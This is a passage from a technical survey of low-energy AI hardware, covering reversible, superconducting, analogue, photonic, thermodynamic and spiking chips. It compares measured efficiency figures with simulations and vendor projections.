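Full energy recovery also requires reversible logic. A circuit can drain a wire gradually only if it still holds the information that determines whether the wire is charged. If it has overwritten that information, it may connect a charged wire to an empty one, and the sudden flow of charge turns energy into heat. Nearly all the available saving comes from switching gradually, and the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing one bit, hardly matters yet. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, expect the energy of a typical logic signal to stop falling at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030, some 70,000 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

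### What the Sandia models promise

Frank did this work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. He and Edwards argue that ordinary CMOS has little room left to improve. The industry's roadmap to 2037 shows only a twofold improvement in switching energy, and perhaps another fourfold is possible before thermal noise becomes a problem. This is much less than Ho and colleagues' 200-fold, largely because Frank and Edwards's figures describe a single logic gate and leave out designs that need fewer gates per operation. According to Frank and Edwards, leading US supercomputers became about 40,000 times more efficient between 1997 and 2022, with roughly 200-fold from better devices and 200-fold from better architecture.

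To estimate what adiabatic switching could add, they modelled a generic logic gate for six generations of transistors between 2022 and 2037. For each generation, they calculated how fast the gates could switch at a range of voltages without exceeding a set power budget per square centimetre. At standard voltages, adiabatic gates did up to 21 times as much switching as conventional ones for the same power. The advantage rose to as much as 104 times when each type ran at its own best voltage, and to about 400 times when both ran at 0.245 volts, the low voltage that suits adiabatic gates best.

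Frank and Edwards conclude that engineers can achieve gains of orders of magnitude only if they apply adiabatic and reversible design aggressively, removing every abrupt voltage change and cutting leakage. They call the results preliminary. Their model ignores both the extra circuitry that a reversible machine needs and the current that leaks through the transistors' gates.

An even more important qualification is that the 21-fold advantage occurs at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, while an H100 uses roughly 86. A conventional gate loses the same energy per operation at any speed, so its speed rises in proportion to the power available. An adiabatic gate loses more energy per operation the faster it runs, so its speed rises only with the square root of the power. At the H100's power density, the advantage therefore shrinks by a factor of √478, or about 22, which eliminates it.

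Adiabatic logic is therefore useful when a designer can spread the work over much more silicon. Frank and Edwards envision stacked chips, where many layers share one cooling system. By the same square-root rule, a stack of 50 adiabatic layers would do about seven times as much work as one conventional layer on the same power, but current AI chips have far fewer layers of logic.

Whether it makes sense to use more chips to save energy depends on prices. For an H100, Ho and colleagues gave $30,000 for the chip and $3,000 for five years of electricity. At those prices, cutting energy use to a third by using three times as many chips would save $2,000 in electricity and add $60,000 in chips. But much of a chip's price is for memory, packaging and the seller's profit. If the additional logic silicon cost $300 per H100's worth, tripling it would add $600 and still save $2,000 in electricity. The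 net saving of $1,400 is about 4% of the $33,000 total, though it would be worth more to an owner short of power.

Other models and simulations also show gains. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated that standard logic gates with only minor changes could cut switching energy tenfold, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about 32-nanometre transistors. Frank's group simulated shift registers, which pass bits along a row, and a resonator with a quality factor (Q) of about 3,000, which could reuse its energy at most about 480 times. But the group modelled only a simple load and still had to build a prototype. It also sent an adiabatic test chip for manufacture in 2020.

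### What Vaire has measured

Frank now works for Vaire Computing, a London start-up founded in 2021 to sell reversible chips. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures progress by the energy recovery factor, the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1. A circuit with a factor of R recovers 1 − 1/R of the energy its logic uses, so a factor of 2 means it recovers 50%.

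This definition reconciles several figures for Vaire's first test chip, Ice River. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company said initial tests suggested the chip could halve electricity use, but that nobody had independently verified this claim. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* attributes the 50% to computer simulations and says the company was still waiting for the physical chip. When Vaire tested the chip in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

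Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a trade-press report, gives recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. These correspond to energy savings of 44% and 29%, so the 30% figure probably refers to the adder. One of the article's headings omits the decimal point and gives the recovery as "177 fold".

The table puts measurements, simulations and forecasts on one scale. The theoretical estimate in the first row comes from the science organisation FirstPrinciples. The last row comes from *Resonant Energy Recycling SRAM Architecture* (2020), which describes a chip that recycles energy in ordinary memory without using reversible logic.

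| Result | Kind of evidence | Reduction in energy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible chips in general | Theoretical estimate | Up to 4,000-fold |
| Frank and Edwards | Model of a logic gate | Up to 21- to 400-fold |
| Hänninen and colleagues | Model of a logic gate | About 10-fold |
| Ice River before manufacture | Circuit simulation | 2-fold |
| Ice River, capacitor bank | Company's measurement | 1.77-fold |
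| Ice River, adder | Company's measurement | 1.41-fold |
| Resonant memory, 144 kilobytes | Measurement on a chip | 1.25- to 1.43-fold |

Ice River's adder therefore saves about the same share of energy as an earlier chip saved in its memory by simpler means. Ordinary progress would also match that saving in only about 17 months at 28% a year, the rate at which 8-bit efficiency rose from the H100 to Rubin.

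The resonator seems to be the main obstacle. If the logic lost no energy, a recovery factor of 1.77 would correspond to a Q of about 11, and coils made on ordinary chips typically have a Q between 5 and 20. A tenfold saving would require a Q above 60, and a 4,000-fold saving one above 25,000. Vaire's engineers could put better coils in a separate layer or package, but they would then have to carry the power clock to the logic without losing the energy saved.

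Ice River still achieved something new. Earlier research chips had shown that reversible logic works, and a group at MIT built a simple reversible processor, Pendulum, in the late 1990s. It appears to be the largest reversible CMOS system so far. Frank told Science News that Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with this kind of power supply on board, and that neither saves a meaningful amount of energy alone. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, said Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. He knows the field well but isn't disinterested, since Frank and Edwards list him as a collaborator on the Sandia programme.

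The chip ran at 500 megahertz, and Vaire hopes to reach 1 gigahertz. The company limited the chip's logic to shift registers and adders so that its engineers could concentrate on the resonator. A second chip was meant to have logic that could compete on speed, power and area. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, the founders said they could hide the differences inside the chip, so that programmers would see a conventional machine. That would spare Vaire much of the software problem Hooker describes.

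FirstPrinciples reported that Vaire planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. In September 2026, *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026), an article in the German technology magazine t3n, called the component promising but said that further demonstrators had to follow. Two months later, Vaire said on its website that it believed all computation would be reversible in 15 years, but the site listed no measurements from a second chip.

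### Switching without resistance

A superconductor carries current with no electrical resistance. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by an extremely thin insulating layer. Pairs of electrons can cross the layer without any voltage until the current reaches a critical value, I, which is around 0.1 milliamps in many logic circuits. Above that value, the junction emits a very short voltage pulse, and one unit of magnetic flux enters or leaves the loop containing the junction. This unit is the flux quantum, Φ₀ = h/2e, or 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of an electron. In most superconducting logic, the pulses represent bits. Each pulse dissipates about I × Φ₀, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 200 zeptojoules.

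The adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, or AQFP, uses less energy by the same principle as adiabatic CMOS. It stores a bit as the direction of the current in a small loop with two junctions. At the start of each cycle the loop has one stable state, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. A gradually rising clock current then raises a ridge in the middle of the valley, while a weak input current tilts the ground to one side, which determines where the ball ends up. Because the ball never falls far, it loses little energy. Researchers at Yokohama National University have measured about 10 zeptojoules per switch, excluding cooling. That is a twentieth of the energy of a pulse, and 20,000 times less than the energy Frank and Edwards expect for a logic signal in silicon around 2030.

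A simulation suggests that such circuits could use even less energy. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) models two coupled flux parametrons, whose energy landscape has four valleys, one for each combination of two bits. To erase a bit when the other bit is 0, the circuit lowers the ridge between two valleys, and the state slides from one into the other. Its kinetic energy then turns into heat. Only one of the four starting states has to slide, so the average loss is about a quarter of the height of the drop.

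The average energy use was 53.6 kT, or about 3 zeptojoules at 4 kelvin. The ridges that protect the other states are about 50 kT high, enough to make accidental crossings negligible. Tang and colleagues also simulated a version that uses the state's momentum to carry it to the correct valley. It was faster and more accurate, and used no more energy. Nobody has built either gate, and both would use far more energy than the theoretical minimum for this operation, 0.347 kT.

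### What the refrigerator adds

Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4 kelvin, as calculated earlier, and real ones need several hundred or more. A rough estimate for AI can assume 300 switches per 4-bit operation, the middle value in Ho and colleagues' model of silicon, with each switch using the measured 10 zeptojoules.

| Watts of cooling per watt removed | 4-bit operations per joule | Compared with Rubin |
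|---|---|---|
| Cooling ignored | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 22,000-fold |
| 74 (ideal) | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 300-fold |
| 400 | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 55-fold |
| 1,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 22-fold |

Cooling thus reduces a lead of more than four orders of magnitude to one or two. Even with a perfect refrigerator, AQFP logic at the measured energy would only match Ho and colleagues' ceiling for ordinary silicon, though silicon is still far below that ceiling. The comparison also favors the superconducting chip, because Rubin's figure includes memory, control circuits and everything else on the package, and AQFP circuits need many additional switches to synchronize signals.

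Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. Its claimed energy advantage over today's chips is a million-fold, but cooling that uses 400 watts for each watt of heat removed would reduce that to 2,500-fold. The result is for a single bit, without the circuits needed to select, write and read it.

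Superconducting chips are also better suited to very large installations than to phones or office computers, because small coolers are much less efficient than large ones. If removing each watt of heat takes 400 watts of electricity, a data centre with 100 megawatts for cooling could remove 250 kilowatts at 4 kelvin. The refrigerators of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, among the largest ever built, can together remove about 144 kilowatts at a slightly higher temperature. Building a 250-kilowatt plant is possible, but it would be a major project.

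### Too few switches and too little memory

The Yokohama group's MANA, a processor that handles 4 bits at a time, is the largest AQFP computer so far. It has just over 20,000 Josephson junctions, compared with Rubin's 336 billion transistors. The group estimated that AQFP logic could be about 80 times as efficient as contemporary silicon, even counting the energy used for cooling, but the estimate compared devices, and MANA itself can run only very simple programs. Other researchers have made test chips with about 800,000 junctions in a long shift register. These chips show that factories can make large numbers of working junctions, but a shift register is much simpler than a processor.

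Josephson circuits are hard to shrink because a smaller loop needs a larger current to hold the same amount of flux. Transistors are at least a thousand times as dense, and the Josephson circuits' high clock speeds, often several gigahertz, make up for only a small part of the difference. Superconducting logic also still lacks the mature design software available for CMOS (Price, Vellaisamy and colleagues, 2026, *A-Graph*). Existing cost models can't handle superconducting designs, whose size is measured in junctions, so Price and colleagues wrote a tool that can.

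Memory is an even greater obstacle for AI, as it was for IBM's abandoned Josephson computer. Demonstrated superconducting memories typically hold thousands of bits, while Rubin's memory holds more than two trillion. A designer could keep the weights in ordinary memory at a higher temperature, but the cables would conduct heat into the cold chip, and reading the weights would take as much energy as before. In the 400-watt case above, reading one 4-bit weight would take as much energy as about 17,000 operations, so the machine would face the same problem as silicon near its ceiling.

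Investors are nonetheless funding new attempts. In June 2025 the start-up Snowcap Compute announced $23 million in funding to build superconducting AI chips. It said they could deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, with cooling included, and planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026. The 25-fold figure is a target rather than a measurement, but it is within the range that the table suggests for bare logic. If complete systems followed in 2030 and ordinary chips kept improving 28% a year from 2025, the lead would shrink to about sevenfold.

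## Prototypes that compute with analogue signals, light or noise

Reversible and superconducting chips do exact arithmetic on bits. Some prototypes instead represent a number by the strength of a current or a beam of light, and use the physical behaviour of these signals to multiply and add. Others draw random numbers from electrical noise, or exchange brief pulses as neurons do. The published efficiency of whole chips of these kinds ranges from about half to five times that of an H100. The claims of 100-fold and 10,000-fold gains come from projections and models.

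### Multiplying with electric currents

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a small resistor wherever a row crosses a column. Each resistor stores one weight as its conductance, G, the inverse of its resistance. The chip applies each input to a row as a voltage, V. By Ohm's law a current of G × V flows through each resistor, so the current is the product of a weight and an input. By Kirchhoff's current law, all the currents that enter a column flow out at its end, so they add up:

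I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

For example, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts across conductances of 10 and 20 microsiemens produce currents of 2 microamps each, which add up to 4 microamps in the column. All the columns work at the same time, so a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once without moving any weights. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often use two resistors per weight and subtract one current from the other.

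The resistors must keep their values when the power is off. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) describes four families of memory that do this. IBM's analogue chips use one of them, phase-change memory. A pulse of current heats a speck of material and changes how much of it is crystalline. The material conducts well where it is crystalline and badly where it is disordered. Two devices that receive the same pulse end up with slightly different conductances. The conductance also drifts, typically falling by about 30% between one minute and one day after writing. The chip can correct the average loss by scaling its outputs, but it can't correct each device's deviation from the average.

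### Multiplying with light

An interferometer splits a beam of light in two, delays one half slightly and recombines the halves. If the delay shifts the wave by an angle φ, a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light leaves by one exit and sin²(φ/2) by the other. With two input beams, the interferometer mixes the inputs in these proportions, which is equivalent to multiplying them by a 2 × 2 matrix.

Larger matrices need a mesh of interferometers. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (Xiang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to 1994, when Reck and colleagues showed how to break any unitary matrix (one that preserves the total power of the light) into steps that each act on two beams. A mesh for 64 beams needs 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 interferometers. An AI model's weights rarely form a unitary matrix, so a computer first factorises the weight matrix M as UΣV, where U and V are unitary and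 Σ only scales each beam. The light then passes through a mesh for V, a row of attenuators for Σ and a second mesh for U.

Another family of designs gives each input its own wavelength of light. For each wavelength, a tiny ring-shaped waveguide lets through a set share of the light, which multiplies that input by a weight. A photodetector then adds up the light that arrives. This works much like a column of a crossbar.

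Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) write in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that light in a chip's waveguide moves at 0.3 to 0.5 times its speed in a vacuum, about as fast as a signal in a good electrical line. They therefore call it a misconception that optical computing is faster because light is. The advantage of optics is that long or numerous connections don't slow the signal, and many wavelengths can share one waveguide. Once the mesh is set, light does the multiplication by passing through it. The machine uses most of its energy to create the N inputs and read the N outputs, while the number of multiplications grows as N².

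### Computing with noise and with pulses

Thermodynamic chips use the thermal noise that designers of other chips try to suppress. The energy U(x) of a circuit with voltages x depends on how its parts are connected. Noise makes the voltages fluctuate, while the circuit pulls them back towards low energy. Eventually, the probability of finding the voltages at x is proportional to e^(−U(x)/kT). An engineer can therefore draw random samples from a distribution by choosing connections that match it and reading the voltages at intervals.

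The same circuit can solve problems that don't seem to involve randomness. If U(x) = ½xᵀAx, where the matrix A describes the connections, the average of xxᵀ is kT × A⁻¹. Measuring how the voltages vary together therefore gives the inverse of A, which a digital computer would have to calculate in many steps. But an average over random samples is imprecise, and halving its error takes four times as many samples.

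A simpler version, the p-bit, flips randomly between 0 and 1, with the odds set by an input. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (Aifer, Belateche and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds as promising for sampling. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one application.) The paper identifies diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, as one of the clearest uses.

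Spiking chips save work by computing only when pulses arrive. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total, adds a weight to it for each incoming pulse, and sends its own pulse when the total crosses a threshold. If 5% of the inputs to the 10,000 × 10,000 layer from the first section fire, the chip does 5 million additions instead of 100 million multiplications and 100 million additions. The saving shrinks if the network needs many rounds of pulses to represent one number. With 20 rounds at 5% each, the chip does 100 million additions.

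According to Katti and colleagues, the brain's grey matter uses about 1.67 of its 3 watts for communication and only 0.05 for computation. This suggests that sending fewer messages over shorter distances would save more energy than more efficient arithmetic, if the same holds for chips.

### Which models they can run

| Hardware | Existing models? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Memory crossbars | Yes, often after extra training with simulated noise | Matrices that change constantly |
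| Interferometer meshes | Only layers with fixed weights | Matrices that change constantly |
| Photonic crossbars with fast modulators | Yes | Converting every number to light |
| Microsoft's optical computer | No, it needs models that repeat a step until the answer settles | The largest such language models have billions of weights |
| Thermodynamic chips | Not directly | Developers have to build models around sampling |
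| Spiking chips | Only after conversion | Spiking models are hard to train and program |

Changing matrices are a problem for language models because of attention, the step that compares each new token with earlier ones. Attention multiplies two sets of numbers that the model has just computed, so a crossbar or mesh would have to load one set as new weights every time. Zhu and colleagues report that factorising even a 12 × 12 matrix for a mesh can take 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A photonic chip with a 5-gigahertz clock would be idle for 7.5 million cycles in that time. Phase-change memory can be rewritten faster, but each device wears out after a limited number of writes.

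How much this limits the speedup depends on the length of the text. In a standard transformer with internal vectors of length d, attention to L earlier tokens accounts for L/(L + 6d) of the operations for each new token. If d is 10,000, attention accounts for 14% of the operations after 10,000 tokens and half after 60,000. Hardware that sped up only the operations on fixed weights could at most double the overall speed at 60,000 tokens.

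Nearly all these machines also rely on ordinary chips for training. Aifer and colleagues want circuits that train themselves, in which each connection adjusts to local conditions as a synapse does. They concede that demonstrations so far have learned only simple tasks and that training in simulation often fails because real hardware differs from the simulation.

### What each bit of precision costs

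Thermal motion makes the voltage on a capacitor of capacitance C fluctuate by about √(kT/C). To distinguish 2ⁿ levels, or n bits, the circuit needs a voltage range 2ⁿ steps wide, with each step larger than the fluctuation by some safety margin m:

V = 2ⁿ × m × √(kT/C)

Charging the capacitor takes CV² of energy, which gives

energy = m² × 4ⁿ × kT

The capacitance cancels out, so choosing a different capacitor does not avoid this energy requirement. Each extra bit quadruples the energy. Averaging repeated runs requires the same increase, because it takes four runs to halve the noise. In digital multiplication, energy grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes four times as much energy in a digital multiplier and 256 times as much for an analogue signal.

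The analogue circuit starts from a much lower energy because one output current sums many products. The table assumes a margin of six and a circuit column with 256 inputs, which does 512 operations. The table's digital column starts from Ho and colleagues' estimate of the best that silicon could achieve. Energies are in femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules).

| Bits | One analogue output | Analogue, per operation | Digital minimum, per operation |
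|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.00007 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 2,500 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 640,000 | 1,250 | 3.4 |

On these assumptions, analogue arithmetic could outperform even perfected digital arithmetic up to about 11 bits, but it is far worse at 16. The comparison favours the analogue circuit because it counts only the output signal and drops digits that a digital chip would keep. An exact sum of 256 products of 8-bit numbers can take 24 bits.

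Computing with light has its own sources of noise. López-March, Macho-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation*, modelled three main ones and checked their predictions on a silicon chip. Thermal noise in the receiver stays the same however bright the light is, so an extra bit of precision takes twice as much light. Shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons, grows with the square root of the brightness, so an extra bit takes four times as much. Flicker in the laser's output grows in proportion to its brightness, so a stronger laser can't overcome it.

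Errors also build up as an analogue signal passes from one circuit to the next, whereas a digital gate restores each bit to a clean 0 or 1. López-March and colleagues propose allowing only certain well-separated signal values, so that the receiver can correct small errors. This recovers some of the robustness of digital logic but leaves fewer values to compute with.

Xiang and colleagues list photonic devices with precisions from about 4 to 11.6 bits. These figures describe how finely engineers can set one weight, and a calculation that combines hundreds of weights can be less precise. Many AI models tolerate low precision, as the industry's move to 4-bit numbers shows, so noise doesn't rule out analogue hardware. But because of the noise, engineers can't raise the precision later without losing much of the energy saving.

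### Converters and the rest of the system

Most of the computer around an analogue multiplier remains digital. Digital-to-analogue converters turn stored numbers into voltages or light, and analogue-to-digital converters turn the results back into digital numbers. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a converter's power is proportional to 2ⁿ × f, where n is the number of bits and f is the number of conversions per second. An 8-bit converter therefore uses 16 times as much power as a 4-bit one at the same speed.

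An analogue-to-digital converter can easily use up all the energy an analogue core saves if too few operations share each reading. Suppose the converter uses 20 femtojoules per level, or about 5 picojoules for an 8-bit reading, which has 256 levels. In a column with 256 inputs, each reading covers 512 operations, so the converter adds 0.01 picojoules per operation. With only eight inputs, each reading covers 16 operations and the converter adds 0.32 picojoules per operation. NVIDIA's Rubin uses about 0.13 picojoules for an entire 8-bit operation, so the eight-input core would use more energy per operation than Rubin even before counting its inputs, lasers or memory.

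Larger arrays spread this overhead over more operations. Zhu and colleagues found in simulations that bigger cores and more wavelengths generally improved efficiency. Raising the clock speed helped less and less, because drivers and receivers used more power as they ran faster. Higher precision reduced efficiency so much that they call it a "precision wall". In all these tests, converting numbers into light used more energy than the laser or the movement of data.

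Even a perfect multiplier improves only its own share of the work. If matrix products use a share x of a system's energy and new hardware makes them s times cheaper, the whole system improves by a factor of

1/(1 − x + x/s)

This is a form of Amdahl's law. If matrix products use 80% of the energy and their energy use falls to zero, the other 20% remains, so the system's energy efficiency improves only fivefold.

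| Share of energy in matrix products | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 6.9-fold | 17-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

The first tenfold saving brings most of the benefit unless matrix products dominate almost completely. Aifer and colleagues accept the law but argue that x can change, because developers already shape models to suit GPUs and could design models that give more of the work to an analogue chip. This is a fair reply, but it depends on finding such models, and nobody has yet shown that they work at scale.

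### What light has done so far

The strongest photonic demonstration on familiar models comes from the company Lightmatter. *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) describes its processor, which has four photonic cores that each multiply by a 128 × 128 matrix. It ran ResNet, which classifies images, and BERT, which analyses text, with accuracy similar to that of electronic processors, according to Scimex's *Computer chips that process at the speed of light*. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* also lists Atari games, the labelling of animals in photographs, and NanoGPT, a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. These models are tiny compared with current language models.

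The measured efficiency is lower than an H100's. Physics World reports 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That comes to 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 and 1.7 trillion for Rubin at 16 bits. If the 78 watts exclude the laser's electricity, the true efficiency is even lower, because a laser draws more power than it emits. In this 16-bit format, groups of numbers share a scale, as they do in NVIDIA's 4-bit format, so the light doesn't necessarily carry 16 bits of precision.

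Lightmatter quotes 200 picoseconds for one matrix-vector product. Four cores of this size do about 131,000 operations per round, so 65.5 trillion operations per second implies a new round only every 2 nanoseconds. The processor as a whole therefore runs at about a tenth of the speed that the light in its cores would allow. Each core takes up 349 square millimetres, and per unit of area, the processor does about 4% as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100.

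The company's founder, Nicholas Harris, called it the first "non-transistor-based technology" to perform complex real-world tasks with such precision, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. The term "non-transistor-based" describes the multiplication accurately but is misleading about the whole computer, in which the optics work alongside 50 billion transistors, more than half as many as an H100 has.

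Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* covered a second photonic machine, from the company Lightelligence, whose paper appeared in *Nature* on the same day. In *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*, Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) used it to solve Ising problems, which involve finding the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting magnets. These problems suit a machine that feeds its output straight back in as input, but they are a poor guide to how it would run a language model.

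Simulations of complete systems look better. Zhu and colleagues simulated three photonic designs on the same small workloads, including the lasers, modulators, converters and memory. One design, a crossbar with fast modulators, was more energy-efficient than NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation accelerator. It could also handle attention, which the interferometer mesh couldn't. But Zhu had led the development of the crossbar, and the group used its own simulator. Nobody has yet measured this advantage on a complete machine.

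### Microsoft's optical computer

Microsoft's design avoids most conversions by keeping the signal analogue through many rounds of computation. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the machine, which encodes 16 numbers in the brightness of 16 tiny lamps. A screen of adjustable pixels multiplies the light by the weights, detectors add it up, and analogue electronics process the result and send it back to the lamps. The machine repeats this round, which takes about 20 nanoseconds, until the values stop changing, then reads out the answer.

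This suits equilibrium models, neural networks whose answer is the state that another round of computation leaves unchanged. The process also resists noise, because each round pulls the state back towards the same answer. Even so, the team had to average the prototype's output. Nine rounds take 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled the result for 6.4 microseconds, about 36 times as long, and averaged up to 11 runs to draw smooth curves.

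The prototype holds 256 weights. It recognised about 95% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test and 86% of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. Running 16 such networks in turn raised this to 98% and 89%. Ordinary networks with as many weights reached 97% and 87%. However, a digital layer with 12,544 weights first reduced each picture from 784 numbers to 16, so the optical part of the smaller network held only about 2% of its weights. The optics still contributed, because the same digital layers classified the pictures less accurately without them.

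The efficiency figure is for a much larger machine that hasn't been built. Kalinin and colleagues estimate that 25 modules could hold 100 million weights, use 800 watts and do 500 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, more than 100 times the 4.5 trillion they give for the latest GPUs. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the requirement for 100 million weights at 50 modules, because the present design uses separate modules for positive and negative weights. If doubling the modules also doubles the power, efficiency falls to 250 trillion operations per joule.

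If the 500 trillion figure is right, the machine's lead over Rubin is 66-fold. That lead would shrink to about ninefold if the machine took eight years to reach the market and ordinary chips improved 28% a year. Equilibrium models also repeat their computation, and on a digital chip Microsoft's models ran about nine times slower than equivalent single-pass networks. If a single pass gives equally good answers, the repetition cancels the remaining lead. Kalinin and colleagues expect repetition to improve reasoning, which would make the comparison more favourable to their machine, but pictures of digits and clothing are too easy to test this.

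Size is another constraint. The proposed hardware would run models with up to 2 billion weights on 1,000 modules, each about 4 centimetres across. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would need 500,000 modules.

### IBM's crossbars

IBM has measured the efficiency of HERMES, a working analogue research chip included in a survey by Katti and colleagues. It has 64 cores with phase-change crossbars and does 9.8 trillion operations per joule in a fast, less precise mode and 2.5 trillion in a slower, more precise one. An H100 does about 2.8 trillion at 8 bits, so HERMES is 3.4 times as efficient in the fast mode and slightly less efficient in the slower one. The H100 has the advantage of a newer manufacturing process.

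HERMES nearly matches software accuracy on small tasks and correctly labels about 93% of the images in the CIFAR-10 test. In 2023 IBM also ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five chips of another design, with almost the same accuracy as in software. That network is the largest among the measured analogue results here, but it is far smaller than a modern language model.

Storing enough weights is the harder problem for IBM's approach. Each of the HERMES chip's 64 cores holds 256 × 256 weights, so the chip holds about 4.2 million. A model with 8 billion weights would need some 1,900 chips. Taalas put a model of that size on one chip by fixing the weights in digital wiring. Katti and colleagues list limited weight density and variation between devices among the main obstacles for chips like HERMES, and rank the converters' energy use below both.

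Engineers can also put memory and arithmetic together without analogue signals. IBM's NorthPole chip does digital arithmetic beside its memory. Perkowitz reports in *The physics of novel computation* that 288 linked NorthPole chips ran language models of certain sizes at favourable speed and power. In 2026 Shahar Kvatinsky and colleagues performed logic inside small magnetic memories, but Perkowitz notes that noise and large-scale production remain problems for that method.

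### Thermodynamic and spiking results

Thermodynamic computing prototypes are the smallest of these machines, although their developers make the boldest claims. In 2025 researchers at the start-up Normal Computing reported a circuit board with eight coupled cells that drew random samples and inverted 8 × 8 matrices. An ordinary processor inverts a matrix of that size almost instantly, so the experiment tested whether the method works, not whether it is faster. The company later announced its first silicon chip, CN101, and claimed energy-efficiency gains of up to 1,000-fold on suitable tasks.

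Extropic, another start-up, estimated in 2025 that its chips could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. Its researchers simulated the image generator on ordinary computers and calculated the chip's energy use from a model of its circuits. The benchmark was again small pictures of clothing. The result gives a reason to build the chip, but it doesn't show that the method works for large images or text.

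Spiking chips are much closer to being products. Katti and colleagues list 15 trillion operations per joule for Intel's Loihi 2 and 6.4 trillion for SpiNNaker2, which is on sale. Perkowitz describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers redesigned a language model with 370 million weights to avoid matrix multiplication. Running on Loihi 2, it was three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU for portable devices and used half the energy. The researchers called the results preliminary.

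Data centres gain less from spikes because they process many tokens together. If each token activates a random 5% of a layer's inputs, the chip can skip fetching 95% of the weights for one token. But it must fetch about 40% of the weights for ten tokens together, and practically all of them for 250. Large batches therefore eliminate the saving in memory traffic, but not the saving in arithmetic. Katti and colleagues think racks of such chips are unlikely to work alongside GPUs in the near term, partly because the chips lack support for large batches.

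### Reading the efficiency figures

Manufacturers usually quote energy efficiency in TOPS/W, or trillions of operations per second per watt, which is the same as trillions of operations per joule. The H100's figure depends heavily on the definition. Katti and colleagues give 5.65 TOPS/W and Kalinin and colleagues give 4.5, while dividing the chip's ordinary 8-bit speed by its 700-watt power gives 2.8. The first figure uses the chip's higher "sparse" speed, and the second may refer to a version with a lower power limit. A competing device could therefore appear twice or half as efficient relative to the H100, depending on which figure is used.

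| Machine | Claim | What the energy covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's processor | 0.8 TOPS/W at 16 bits | Processor and light, perhaps not the laser's losses | Measured |
| IBM's HERMES | 2.5 or 9.8 TOPS/W | Chip | Measured |
| Intel's Loihi 2 | 15 TOPS/W | Chip | Published peak |
| Zhu and colleagues' photonic crossbar | Better than a B200 | Lasers, converters, modulators and memory | Simulated |
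| Microsoft's optical computer | 500 TOPS/W | 25 future modules | Projected |
| Extropic's design | 10,000 times less energy than a GPU | Future chip | Modelled |

None of the measured figures covers a whole data-centre system, with its host computers, networks and cooling. Peak figures for GPUs don't either, so it is reasonable to compare one chip with another, but not a photonic core with a complete GPU, because the core's figure can leave out parts it needs to run. For example, some optical networks have classified images with less than one detected photon per multiplication, which works because the detector adds up the light from many multiplications and the total is bright enough to measure. A photon of green light carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the detected light amounts to less than that per multiplication, but this excludes the laser's losses and the energy used by the modulators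 and the electronics that read the detector.

### How far the physical argument goes

Aifer and colleagues, half of whom work at Normal Computing, argue for all these machines on the grounds that ordinary chips spend energy enforcing ideal behaviour that many AI tasks don't fully need. The gates in ordinary chips must retain no trace of earlier inputs, pass signals in one direction, give the same output for the same input every time and run on a common clock. A multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a digital circuit may need only a handful of components if the designer accepts some noise.

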